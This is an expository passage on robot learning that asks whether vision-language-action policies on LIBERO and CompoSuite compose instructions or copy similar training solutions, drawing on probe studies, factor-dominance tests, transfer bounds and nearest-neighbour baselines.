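LIBERO-Spatial has no swaps because all its tasks share one goal. When OpenVLA-OFT received an unreadable instruction on LIBERO-Goal, it performed a single default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. It therefore completed the instructed task only when that was the default.

A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites followed 98% of swapped instructions on Goal and none on Object, so separate training runs do not explain the difference between suites.

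The 97% success rate on LIBERO-Goal shows that the instruction selects the behaviour, but not that the policy composes the parts of the instruction, because the policy was trained on all ten sentences in that scene. A table that matches each sentence to one memorised behaviour would give the same result. Approximate matching could also explain why OpenVLA-OFT still did the instructed task in 74% of attempts when only the content words were left.

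Liu and colleagues found earlier that policies learned the LIBERO tasks no better from embeddings of full descriptions than from embeddings of task numbers. A task number identifies a task but contains no information about its parts, so the policies may have used the descriptions only as labels.

The swaps on LIBERO-Object are closer to a test of composition. The layout and the requested item both occur in training, but the policy has never had to fetch that item in that layout, so the swapped task is a held-out combination. OpenVLA-OFT almost never solved it, despite its near-perfect score on the suite. This is strong evidence that the policy does not recombine targets and layouts. It does not show that the architecture cannot, since training never required the policy to separate the two.

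Whether a policy ignores a redundant instruction also depends on how it was trained. When the instruction was swapped on Object, π0.5 completed neither the instructed task nor the scene's usual one in 42% of attempts. The instructions influenced its behaviour but often did not lead to a completed task.

Xie and Alanwar tried to make a policy ignore its instructions by making them redundant. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using one colour per task. The image therefore identified the task in every training frame, so H(ℓ | v) was zero. This redundancy alone was not enough to make the policy ignore its instructions. It still followed 92% of swapped instructions, against 93% for a control policy trained without the square. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy did the task that the square indicated in only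 7–8% of attempts.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the pretrained model could already fit the data using the instruction, so it never learned the new cue. A benchmark's layout can thus make an instruction unnecessary without causing every policy to ignore it. They also call their ordering of the suites a correlation over three cases.

### Instructions that a policy encodes but does not follow

A policy that reaches for the wrong object might have lost the instruction somewhere inside the network. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the instruction inside two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

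All four policies behaved in much the same way. When the instruction named another visible and reachable item in a LIBERO-Object scene, they completed the new task in 0–11.5% of attempts and the original one in 69.5–95%. On real robots, π0.5 completed the new task in 5.8% of attempts and the original in 74.2%, while GR00T managed 3.3% and 90.8%. In simulation, the split between the two tasks for π0.5 was less even than Xie and Alanwar found, possibly because the two studies used different fine-tuned versions.

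The instructions nevertheless affected the policies. Jiang and colleagues replaced either the nouns in an instruction or the whole sentence with unrelated text, and scored the policy on its original task. These are the success rates of π0.5:

| Suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

The middle column for Object suggests that π0.5 hardly needed the name of the item, yet a random sentence reduced its successes by a third. An unfamiliar sentence can evidently disturb a policy's movements even if the policy does not use the instruction to select a target. A drop after removing or corrupting the instruction therefore shows only that the instruction has some influence. Swapping in another task's instruction is more informative, because the experimenter can see whether the robot attempts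 the newly named task.

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to test whether the policy still encoded the name of the new target. The probes identified the instructed item almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T, before and after fine-tuning, which rules out the explanation that the network had lost the name. But the test is easy to pass, because the probes read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words.

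The policies' intermediate predictions of the next actions also changed with the instruction. Naming another item in the scene changed them more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence generally changed them most. These measurements show the size of a change but not whether it brings the arm closer to the named item.

Jiang and colleagues then used the attention weights and the values they multiply to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the actions. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. They conclude that instructions contribute weakly compared with images or the robot's own state.

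However, the share predicts behaviour poorly. It stayed within a narrow range on LIBERO, although random sentences had a far larger effect on Goal than on Object. The share was tiny on RoboTwin, but a random sentence cut success from 72.8% to 48.9% in the benchmark's standard scenes.

In another analysis, Jiang and colleagues compared π0.5 and GR00T before and after fine-tuning. They split the activity at the instruction's words into 12 components and measured how much each depended on the scene and how much on the named target. From the second layer on, fine-tuning made every component depend more on the scene and less on the target. This fits the behaviour, but they do not claim to have established a causal mechanism. That would require changing the stored target inside the network and checking whether the arm went to a different object.

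### Relying on one word in place of another

A policy can also use part of an instruction and ignore the rest. *Scale Up Strategically* examines which words a policy relies on when training makes some of them redundant. Its simulated robot receives instructions such as "Grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table", which have up to five parts, called factors: verb, size, colour, object and position.

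For each pair of factors, the researchers fine-tuned a policy on 300 demonstrations in which each value of one factor always occurred with the same value of the other. In the colour and object experiment, cubes were always red, spheres yellow, cups blue, cars orange, pyramids green and stars black. The policy could therefore find the right object from either word alone. They then tested it in 400 attempts with new pairings, in scenes where the two words pointed to different choices.

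For example, the robot would be told to grasp the blue cube when the scene contains a blue cup and a red cube but no blue cube, so it has to choose by colour or by object. When one of the two factors is the verb, a correct response does exist. Suppose that training paired "grasp" with spheres and "pull" with cars, and the instruction is to grasp the car. The robot can follow the instruction, grasp the sphere because of the verb, or pull the car because of the object.

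The Factor Dominance Rate for factors f₁ and f₂ is

FDR(f₁, f₂) = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + ε)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of attempts in which the robot wrongly followed f₁ or f₂ alone, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the robot chose by colour in 236 attempts and by object in 64, the rate would be (236 − 64) / 300, or 57.3%. This is the rate that the study reports for π0.5, and it means that colour won about 79% of the attempts that counted.

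The researchers tested π0.5, its predecessor π0, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.7, X-VLA and Genie Envisioner, which is built on a video model. In the table, a positive rate favours the factor in the second column.

| Pair | Factor that usually wins | Policies in which it wins | Range of rates in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and object | colour | 6 of 6 | 17.5% to 57.3% |
| Colour and size | colour | 6 of 6 | 30.9% to 56.0% |
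| Colour and position | colour | 6 of 6 | 8.4% to 39.5% |
| Colour and verb | colour | 6 of 6 | 1.0% to 22.0% |
| Object and size | object | 6 of 6 | 1.6% to 52.4% |
| Object and position | object | 4 of 6 | −3.8% to 20.9% |
| Object and verb | object | 5 of 6 | −16.0% to 25.3% |
| Position and verb | position | 5 of 6 | −4.5% to 14.2% |
| Position and size | position | 5 of 6 | −19.8% to 32.0% |
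| Verb and size | verb | 6 of 6 | 4.5% to 41.3% |

The study ranks colour, object, position, verb and size in that order overall, with OpenVLA-OFT as the main exception. The top and bottom of this ranking are better supported than the middle. With 400 attempts, chance alone can move a rate by about ten percentage points in either direction. Many of the position and verb rates are smaller than that, and so is colour's lead over verb in five of the six policies.

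The counts also depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model that classified the recordings by which factor the robot had followed. Its labels matched human labels in 88.7% of cases, but the comparison covered only 80 attempts, all by π0.5. The published prompt for the verb experiments covers which action the robot performed but not which object it touched, so correctly grasping the car is hard to distinguish from grasping the sphere by mistake.

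The rate also excludes successes, so a policy that nearly always grasps the car correctly could still have an extreme rate if its few errors all went the same way. Where no object fits the instruction, even a policy that uses both words has to favour one of them. The experiment therefore shows which of two redundant words a policy relies on. A policy trained on many pairings of colour and object might use both.

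The researchers then tested whether different training data would help. Their strategy, V, uses the order of factors to select one line of the grid of combinations, then adds the diagonal and the cells next to it. They compared it with random selection and a pattern called L, which covers one full row and one full column. All three used the same number of demonstrations and a similar number of changes from one combination to the next.

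In simulation, V matched or beat the other two in most settings. It led the better alternative by ten points on colour and object, and by 14 on position and size with GR00T. When all five factors varied, 400 demonstrations chosen by V gave better results than 800 chosen by the other methods. However, V reached 51% on verb and size with π0.5, while random selection reached 68%.

The researchers also trained GR00T on a real robot with three tasks, each with 16 instructions in a four-by-four grid. In one task, the robot had to put a bun of a given colour in a given steamer basket.

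| Real-robot task and number of demonstrations | L | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Bun, 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Pizza, 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cup, 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

L did worst, even though a policy that adds one contribution per word could in principle fill in the whole grid from L's row and column. The choice of training combinations therefore clearly mattered. It is less clear that the gain came from attention to neglected factors, because neither alternative keeps V's shape and reverses the order of factors, and the diagonal cells alone give each word more partners.

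The success rates also mix familiar and new instructions, because the researchers tested all 16 in each task. As described, V's pattern covers at least nine of them, and perfect performance on those nine alone would give a 56% success rate. The study reports successes on bun instructions outside the training set, but the overall rates do not separate them from the rest.

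## Success by reusing the solution to a similar task

A policy can use its whole task description without recombining anything, by finding the most similar training task and repeating the behaviour it learned there. Whether this is good enough depends on how much reward the old behaviour earns on the new task. For some families of tasks, there is a mathematical limit on how much reward the policy can lose this way.

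### How much an old solution can lose

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, derived such a limit for tasks that share an environment and differ only in what they reward. They write the reward in task i as

r_i(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w_i

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. φ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe what just happened, and w_i is a list of weights that set how much each feature is worth in task i. In one test environment, an agent crosses four rooms to reach a goal and can collect three kinds of object on the way. The features record whether the agent is at the goal or on an object of each kind, and the weights are the rewards for those events. A new set of weights defines a new task, because an object that was worth collecting may now be worth avoiding.

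Suppose that an agent has the best policy for task j and keeps using it on task i. Let δ be the largest difference between the two tasks' rewards for the same action in the same state. The loss then has a limit, for the following reasons:

1. The environment has not changed, so the old policy produces the same movements in both tasks. Its reward differs by at most δ at each step. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step, so its total return differs by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).
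2. The best possible return on the new task exceeds the best possible return on the old one by at most δ/(1 − γ). If the gap were larger, the best policy for the new task would also beat the best policy for the old task at the old task, which is a contradiction.
3. In the worst case, both differences count against the old policy. It therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy for the new task.

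The main theorem replaces δ with a distance between the tasks' weights:

Q_i*(s, a) − Q_i^π(s, a) ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] × (φ_max × min_j ‖w_i − w_j‖ + ε)

The left side is the loss. Q_i*(s, a) is the expected return on task i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for that task. Q_i^π(s, a) is the expected return if it takes the same action and then follows the transferred policy π. On the right, φ_max is the maximum length of the feature vector φ, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is the distance between the weights of tasks i and j, and min_j selects the closest trained task. The last term, ε, is the largest error in the agent's estimates of how well its old policies would do on the new task.

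In each state, the policy π in the theorem takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of the old policies, so it may switch between them instead of copying just one. But if the estimates are exact, the limit for π is the same as for running the policy for the closest task. Good performance within the limit is therefore no evidence that switching between policies helped.

If features have length at most 1, the closest trained task is at a distance of 0.05 and there is no estimation error, the limit on the loss is 0.1/(1 − γ). If no reward exceeds 1, the maximum return is 1/(1 − γ), so the agent loses at most 10% of the maximum, whatever the value of γ. At γ = 0.99, this is at most 10 out of 100.

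Nearby tasks are guaranteed a minimum of behavioural similarity. Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent could cover a whole space of tasks with a library of old solutions. The number of solutions it needs depends on how many ways the tasks can vary. If they differ in a single weight between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced training tasks are enough to put every new task within 0.05 of one of them. With four such weights, a simple grid needs 160,000 training tasks. Copying can therefore succeed with few training tasks on a benchmark whose tasks lie close together, but it needs far more when tasks vary in many independent ways.

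The theorem applies to few of the held-out combinations in robotics, because it requires the environment to behave identically in both tasks. Swapping the arm, the object or the obstacle in CompoSuite changes the physics. Of the twelve tasks that differ from a given task in only one part, the theorem could cover at most the three with a different objective.

The requirement that rewards be a weighted sum of features is easier to meet, since one can always add the reward itself as a feature. But the choice of features determines which tasks count as close. In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained a two-jointed simulated arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight more. Each feature was the negative distance to one target, and each task gave a weight of 1 to its own target and 0 to the others. Any two tasks are then √2 apart, however close their targets are. The theorem guarantees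 very little here, yet the agent's performance on the eight untrained targets improved as it learned the other four. The step-by-step argument with δ is more informative, because the rewards for two targets cannot differ by more than the distance between the targets.

The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the loss, so a large distance does not imply a large loss. For example, doubling every weight moves a task a long way from the original but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Even when the distance is small, the limit can be too loose to guarantee success. If the robot earns a single reward of 1 for finishing and nothing before that, it can never earn more than 1 in total. At γ = 0.95, the limit in the example above is a loss of 2, so it does not rule out complete failure.

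### Networks that retrieve recorded actions

The theorem shows that copying can be enough, but it doesn't show that trained networks copy. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for copying in diffusion policies, a common type of robot policy. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in steps, guided by camera images, until a sequence of actions remains. The network typically has over 100 million parameters but trains on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Researchers usually train it until it clearly overfits, yet it still performs well on the robot.

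He et al. propose that the network works like a lookup table, matching the current image to the most similar training image and outputting the actions that followed it in the demonstration. The robot takes a new image after each sequence of actions, so it can still react to changes by looking up a different sequence.

To test this, they recorded 30 demonstrations of a robot grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. After training, they placed the cup between the familiar positions, slid it through the empty square and slid it out of the camera's view. They also added unfamiliar objects and shadows, and finally replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. They scored each sequence of actions with

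S = 1 − d(generated, closest) / d(closest, second closest)

where d is the average distance between matching points on two sequences, and "closest" and "second closest" are the training sequences most like the generated one. An exact replay scores 1, and a sequence halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5.

The scores stayed close to 1. When the cup stood between familiar positions, the policy followed one of the four surrounding demonstrations rather than blending them. It reproduced a training sequence even when the image showed a cat or a dog, and with strange images it tended to repeat the same one or two sequences. This is strong evidence of copying, since a network that generated new actions would be unlikely to match old ones so exactly. But the score does not measure whether the copied actions were right for the situation, as He and colleagues stress.

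They then built the table explicitly. Their Action Lookup Table, or ALT, uses a small network to turn the robot's observations into short codes. Training gives similar codes to two altered versions of the same moment and different codes to different moments. ALT stores a code for every moment in the demonstrations. When the robot is running, ALT finds the closest stored code and plays the actions that followed it, or raises a warning if no stored code is close enough. The researchers compared it with the diffusion policy and with a nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels, with the cup in familiar positions:

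| Method | Identifies the right demonstration | Completes the task on the robot | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on raw pixels | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |

ALT also needed less than 1% of the diffusion policy's memory. The equal success rates show that a lookup table can solve the task, though they do not prove that the diffusion policy is one. The lookup that used raw pixels identified the right demonstration every time but completed fewer than two thirds of the attempts. Lookups therefore need care when used as a basis for comparison, because their success depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

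This was a single task with a small dataset, and He and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for larger datasets. A toy experiment of theirs suggests that policies trained on far more demonstrations might copy less. When they trained a large diffusion network to generate points on the outline of a star, it only reproduced its training points when given 20 of them, but filled in the whole outline when given 100,000.

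In other settings, a lookup has beaten large trained networks. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, tested an agent called Retrieve and Play, which has no trained policy at all. At each step it finds the most similar state in a set of demonstrations and performs the action recorded there. They compared it with JAT, an open reproduction of the general-purpose agent Gato, on five simulated robot tasks and three Atari games that were absent from JAT's training. In the table, 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 that of an expert:

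| Agent | How it uses demonstrations of the new task | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and Play | copies the action from the closest state | 0.473 |
| REGENT | combines that action with a trained network's output | 0.602 |
| JAT, smaller training set | receives the closest states as extra input | 0.165 |
| JAT, full training set | fine-tunes a small number of parameters on them | 0.143 |
| JAT, full training set | does not use them | 0.040 |
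| New network | trains on them from scratch | 0.004 |

Retrieve and Play's scores varied widely around the mean. With the largest set of demonstrations, it scored 0.82 on Ms. Pac-Man and 0.05 on Alien. It had demonstrations of the test task itself, so none of its successes were zero-shot. The comparison shows how well plain copying can work when a close enough recording exists, and that a more elaborate agent may do much worse with the same recordings.

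REGENT, the best agent in the table, copies more or less depending on how familiar the state is. For continuous actions, its output is

e^(−10d) × copied action + (1 − e^(−10d)) × network's action

where d is the distance to the closest recorded state, on a scale from 0 to 1. At d = 0.01 the copied action has a weight of about 90%, and at d = 0.3 about 5%. Sridhar and colleagues built this mixture in by hand, but an ordinary network could learn something similar. Evidence that a policy copies close to its training data therefore does not settle what it does further away.

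### What happens when the test moves away from training

If a benchmark's test tasks are close to its training tasks, a policy that copies training solutions should do well on them and fail when the test tasks are less similar. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on LIBERO, where many vision-language-action models score above 90%. The usual LIBERO test repeats the training tasks, with differences in starting position too small to see.

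Zhou and colleagues changed one aspect at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings or the task itself. A changed task has a different target or action, built from elements that occurred in training. They tested the models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task.

Success rates fell close to zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when objects were moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4. The robots reached for where the object had been in training. In one example, they removed the target, a bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle had been.

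In a direct test of composition, a model followed an instruction to put the bowl on the stove and a separate instruction to turn on the stove, but consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both. Instead, it replayed fragments of familiar movements. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model lacks compositional reasoning.

The example is well designed because it first confirms that the model can do each part alone, but the failure has other possible causes. In the combined task, the robot has to turn on the stove with the bowl already on it and the arm in an unusual place. If the model can turn on the stove only from its usual starting position, it will fail even if it interprets the instruction correctly. Someone could test this by starting the robot with the bowl on the stove and asking only for the second step. If the robot still failed, the problem would be that the skill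 works from too few starting states. If it succeeded, the problem would be interpreting the longer instruction or moving from one step to the next.

The results with moved objects are even weaker evidence about composition. They are good evidence that the models depend on remembered positions, but a policy can do that and still compose. Suppose the four dishes stand 40 cm apart, and after training the experimenter slides the whole row 15 cm to one side. A robot that goes to a dish's old position now misses by 15 cm, more than the permitted 10 cm, even if it can compose.

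| What the policy does | Held-out tasks solved, dishes in their usual places (of 4) | Training tasks solved, dishes moved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Recombines grip and destination, using remembered dish positions | 4 | 0 |
| Copies a neighbour task with the same object, but locates the dish by camera | 0 | 12 |

Moving the dishes makes the policy that composes look worse than the one that copies. The test is still useful, because a robot that cannot find a displaced dish has little practical value. But the test measures whether the policy uses the camera to locate objects. Testing whether the policy recombines what it learned requires a new combination.

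Changing the task is closer to a test of composition, because the new target or action appeared in training. Failure on the changed task is better evidence against composition, although an unfamiliar sentence or layout could also cause it.

### Results from 2026

Later models do better, though mostly not well. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, introduced a model that computes a set of internal vectors before it chooses its actions, and compared it with four others on LIBERO-PRO. These are the averages over the four LIBERO suites:

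| Model | New look of objects | Reworded instruction | Moved objects | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 27.6% | 59.0% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| X-VLA | 78.4% | 82.9% | 1.6% | 16.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| π0.5 | 86.0% | 94.5% | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Continuous Reasoning | 84.6% | 94.9% | 39.3% | 37.1% |

Wu and colleagues note that a policy can pass the tests in the first two columns by replaying almost the same actions and ignoring the change, so high scores on those tests don't rule out copying.

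The last two columns confirm that dependence on position and failure on new tasks do not always occur together. VLA-Adapter never succeeded with moved objects in any suite, but it solved about a fifth of the changed tasks, including almost half of those in LIBERO-Spatial. In that suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 13.5% of the time with moved objects but solved none of the changed tasks. VLA-Adapter ranks last on moved objects but third on changed tasks, so its ranking would depend on which of the two an evaluation reported.

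*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up benchmark from an overlapping team, reaches a more cautious conclusion than the original. It describes the same failures, such as robots reaching for an absent target, but adds that these observations "do not by themselves establish memorization". It tests 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, 22 present from the start of the attempt and 20 introduced while the robot is moving. The task's goal stays the same throughout, so the benchmark measures robustness, not composition.

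Success rates fell sharply, but mostly not to zero. With changes present from the start, average success was between 34% and 71%, which is 25 to 42 percentage points below each policy's score on the unchanged tasks. With changes during the attempt, it was between 35% and 82%. When the target object moved, either before or during the attempt, five policies examined more closely succeeded in 21% to 62% of attempts. Zhou and colleagues reported that some models failed completely under some changes, but these results show that current policies do not typically do so under every disturbance.

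More varied training data can remove some of the weakness. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.8% success on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark with seven kinds of change, after training on additional, altered demonstrations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes fine-tuning π0.5 on eight tasks under disturbed conditions, with ten demonstrations per task, and testing it on other tasks. Its success rose from 20% to 96% with an obstacle in its path, but only from 62% to 69% with moved objects.

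Such gains could come from copying or composing, because altered demonstrations bring the training data closer to the test, which helps both kinds of policy. One comparison in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* suggests that the benefit can be narrow. When that benchmark's changes were present from the start, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 59.2% after fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data and 59.3% after fine-tuning only on the original suites.

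In *MESA*, a benchmark designed to separate several kinds of generalisation, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) object to follow-ups of this type. They argue that tests built on LIBERO keep its training data, which encourage overfitting, and that all current models then score near zero, so the results cannot be used to rank them.

The point about training data is sound. If every demonstration of a task has the target in nearly the same place, a network can fit them perfectly without learning to locate it. A score of zero then reflects the demonstrations as much as the model, and the same architecture might do well with better data, as π0.5 did with obstacles. The point about ranking is weaker now than it was in 2025. On moved objects in LIBERO-PRO, three of the five models in the table above still score below 6%, so the test barely separates those three, but the other two reach 27% and 39%.

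A test that cannot rank models can still help interpret their scores on other tests. If several models score above 90% on LIBERO but close to zero once the task changes, none of their LIBERO scores was evidence of composition.

### A nearest-neighbour baseline

Making the test tasks less similar to the training tasks is an indirect way to detect copying, because it also introduces other difficulties. A more direct control keeps the held-out tasks unchanged and measures how well copying the solution to a similar training task works on them. Researchers should report this number alongside a policy's success on held-out combinations.

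The simplest version copies the solution to a whole task. For each held-out task, the experimenter takes the behaviour that solves each neighbour task, runs it on the held-out task and records the best success rate. Mendez and colleagues ran a check of this kind on CompoSuite. Choosing the best neighbour after the fact favours copying, since a real policy would have to find that neighbour without trying them all. This bias is useful in a control, because if the policy still does much better, a lucky choice of neighbour cannot explain its success.

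Another version looks up individual states, as Retrieve and Play does. To be a fair comparison for zero-shot success, it must search only the recordings of training tasks, whereas Sridhar and colleagues let it search demonstrations of the new task. It also needs a good measure of similarity. In the cup experiment, copying completed 63% of attempts when the lookup compared raw pixels, and all of them with a better lookup. A low score from a single similarity measure is therefore weak evidence that copying fails, so experimenters should try several measures and report the highest score.

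Another complication with looking up individual states is that the lookup can switch between recordings during an attempt. When the task is "key in dish 1", it might pick up the key as in "key in dish 2" and then, while holding the key, follow a recording of "coin in dish 1". Joining parts of two old solutions to solve the held-out task would be a simple form of sequential composition. Copying whole tasks is therefore the cleaner control for claims about composition, while looking up states tests whether the benchmark requires a trained policy at all.

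Researchers should compare the policy with copying task by task, because the two can have the same average success rate while solving different tasks. Suppose each solves half of the held-out tasks. If they solve the same half, the policy may be doing nothing more than copying. If they solve different halves, with no tasks in common, copying explains none of the policy's successes.

If a policy scores much higher than a baseline that copies the solution to a similar training task, this rules out only the kind of copying that the experimenter tried. A policy that adds separate contributions from each part of a task would also beat the baseline. Without the baseline, even a perfect score is hard to interpret. On the four held-out dish tasks, for example, copying the solution to the best neighbouring task solves none when the dishes are 40 cm apart and all four when they are pushed together.

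## The CompoSuite tests for task similarity

Mendez and colleagues ran two checks to test whether their CompoSuite agents were copying solutions from similar tasks, but both have gaps. Another experiment in the same 2022 paper, which they designed as a harder test of generalisation, is more informative about similarity than either check.

### Three kinds of agent

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with 10 million time steps of practice on each task.

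The single-task agents are small separate networks, one for each task. They receive no task description, because it would never change. They cannot generalise to held-out tasks, but serve as a reference for how hard the tasks are to learn.

The shared agent is one larger network that trains on all the tasks and receives the task description along with its other inputs. Its design does not separate what it learns about arms from what it learns about objects.

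The modular agent consists of 16 small networks, one for each part in CompoSuite. The task description selects four of them, and the agent runs them in a fixed order: obstacle, object, objective, arm. Suppose a Jaco arm has to put a plate on the shelf, and there is a doorway in front of the plate. The doorway module processes the doorway's position and passes its result to the plate module, which passes its own result to the shelf module. The Jaco module then outputs the movements. Every task with a Jaco arm trains the same Jaco module. The modular agent has about as many parameters as the shared one, but its designers also built in which readings belong to which part. For example, the object module receives the object's position but not the joint angles.

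These are the average success rates on held-out tasks over three training runs:

| Training tasks | Shared agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| 56 of all 256 | 18% | 8% |
| 224 of all 256 | 41% | 88% |
| 32 of the 64 with the IIWA arm | 49% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 with pick and place | 22% | 40% |
| 32 of the 64 with no obstacle | 18% | 9% |
| 32 of the 64 with the hollow box | 13% | 12% |

A modular design did not by itself ensure generalisation. The modular agent did far better than the shared one after 224 training tasks, but worse after 56, and much worse on the tasks of a single arm. Mendez and colleagues attribute the single-arm result to each module training on too few tasks. With 32 IIWA tasks, each object, obstacle and objective module trains on about eight. This cannot fully explain the result, because the arm, object and obstacle modules had equally few tasks in the pick-and-place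 experiment, where the modular agent reached 40%.

Part of the difference after 224 tasks comes from how well the agents learned their training tasks. The single-task agents succeeded in about 40% of attempts, and the modular agent reached about twice that rate. The shared agent did only slightly better than the single-task agents on its training tasks, and adding more tasks did not help it. Its 41% success rate on held-out tasks is therefore close to its rate on training tasks.

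Impossible tasks do not explain the failures, because on all but one of the 256 tasks, at least one trained agent had some success.

### Predicting success from the best neighbour

The first check starts from a prediction. If an agent solves a held-out task by reusing its policy for a similar training task, its success should rise and fall with the success of that policy. Mendez and colleagues tested this in four steps:

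1. They selected the held-out tasks on which the agent had at least some success.
2. For each of these, they ran the policies for its neighbour tasks. In a network that serves every task, the policy for a neighbour is the same network with the neighbour's description.
3. They kept the success rate of the neighbour policy that did best.
4. They computed how well this rate predicted the agent's own success rate with the correct description.

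They measured prediction with R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for. R² was 0.19 for the shared agent and 0.03 for the modular one. They concluded that the shared agent's generalisation came from the compositional properties of the tasks and was unlikely to come from policies for other tasks.

An R² of 0.19 is low, but it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, so the neighbours' scores had some predictive value. The larger problem is that R² measures whether two sets of scores vary together, and copying could work very well on a benchmark where they do not.

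Here is an invented example with six held-out tasks and two possible sets of neighbour scores:

| Held-out task | Agent | Best neighbour, benchmark X | Best neighbour, benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Average | 90% | 93% | 10% |
| R² with the agent's scores | | 0 | 1 |

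On benchmark X, copying the best neighbour would do slightly better than the agent, yet R² is zero. On benchmark Y, copying almost never works, yet R² is 1 because each neighbour's score is exactly 80 points below the agent's. Under this check, the agent would look as if it were copying on Y and composing on X. The averages are a much better guide to where copying could explain the agent's success.

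The problem is worst for an agent that succeeds on nearly every task, as the modular agent did after 224 training tasks. Its scores vary little, so hardly anything could predict them. On the four held-out dish tasks with the dishes pushed together, a composing policy and its best neighbours all score 100%, so R² cannot be calculated.

Excluding the tasks that the agent never solved can also change the result. The exclusion is reasonable because the aim is to explain the agent's successes, but copying would also produce shared failures. Suppose benchmark X had six more tasks on which both the agent and its best neighbour scored zero. Including them would raise R² from 0 to 0.97. After 224 training tasks, the shared agent still failed in more than half of its attempts at held-out tasks, so the exclusion may have removed many of those tasks.

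The check also covers only one form of reuse. Mendez and colleagues considered only single-part neighbours, to save computation, and assumed that a copying agent would use the best one. If an agent picked a worse neighbour, its scores would follow that neighbour instead.

A low R² also does not rule out an agent that draws on several neighbouring tasks. Suppose a Jaco arm has to put a plate on the shelf with a wall in front of the goal. The agent could carry the plate past the wall as it does in a pick-and-place task, then finish as it does in a shelf task without an obstacle. The first task's policy would leave the plate in the bin, and the second's might hit the wall. Both policies could therefore score zero on a task that the agent solves by joining them. Joining them in this way is sequential rather than functional composition.

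### Giving the agent a wrong description

The second check tested whether one policy might be enough for several tasks. Mendez and colleagues trained agents on 224 tasks, then ran them with descriptions in which one of the four parts was wrong. For each task, they tried all three wrong arms, then all three wrong objects, and did the same for the other two parts. They ranked the three wrong choices for each kind of part by the agent's success, then averaged the ranked scores over tasks. They did this for both training and held-out tasks.

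A wrong arm, object or objective reduced success substantially, especially for the modular agent, and a wrong arm reduced it most. A wrong obstacle had a much smaller effect, particularly for the shared agent. Mendez and colleagues infer that the shared agent's policy is somewhat insensitive to obstacles, and conclude that an agent must specialise its policy to each task to solve CompoSuite.

The result does show that the agents did not use a single behaviour for every task. They clearly depended on the task description, which also distinguishes CompoSuite from benchmarks such as LIBERO-Object.

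On training tasks, though, a policy that had only memorised a table of tasks and movements would show the same drop, even if it had learned nothing about how tasks divide into parts. If the task is "key in dish 2" but the policy is given the description "key in dish 3", it looks up the movement for dish 3 and fails.

The held-out tasks provide better evidence. A policy that could only copy a neighbour would do no better with the correct description than with the description of the neighbour it copies. The agents did much better with the correct arm, object and objective, so they were generally not copying neighbours that differed in one of these.

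The agent could still copy what it does on a neighbouring task that differs only in the obstacle, because a wrong obstacle made so little difference. A random split into 224 training tasks and 32 held-out tasks nearly always leaves each held-out task at least one such neighbour in training. To the extent that the obstacle does not affect what the shared agent does, CompoSuite requires closer to 64 behaviours than 256, one for each combination of arm, object and objective. Almost every held-out task would then require a behaviour the agent had already practised.

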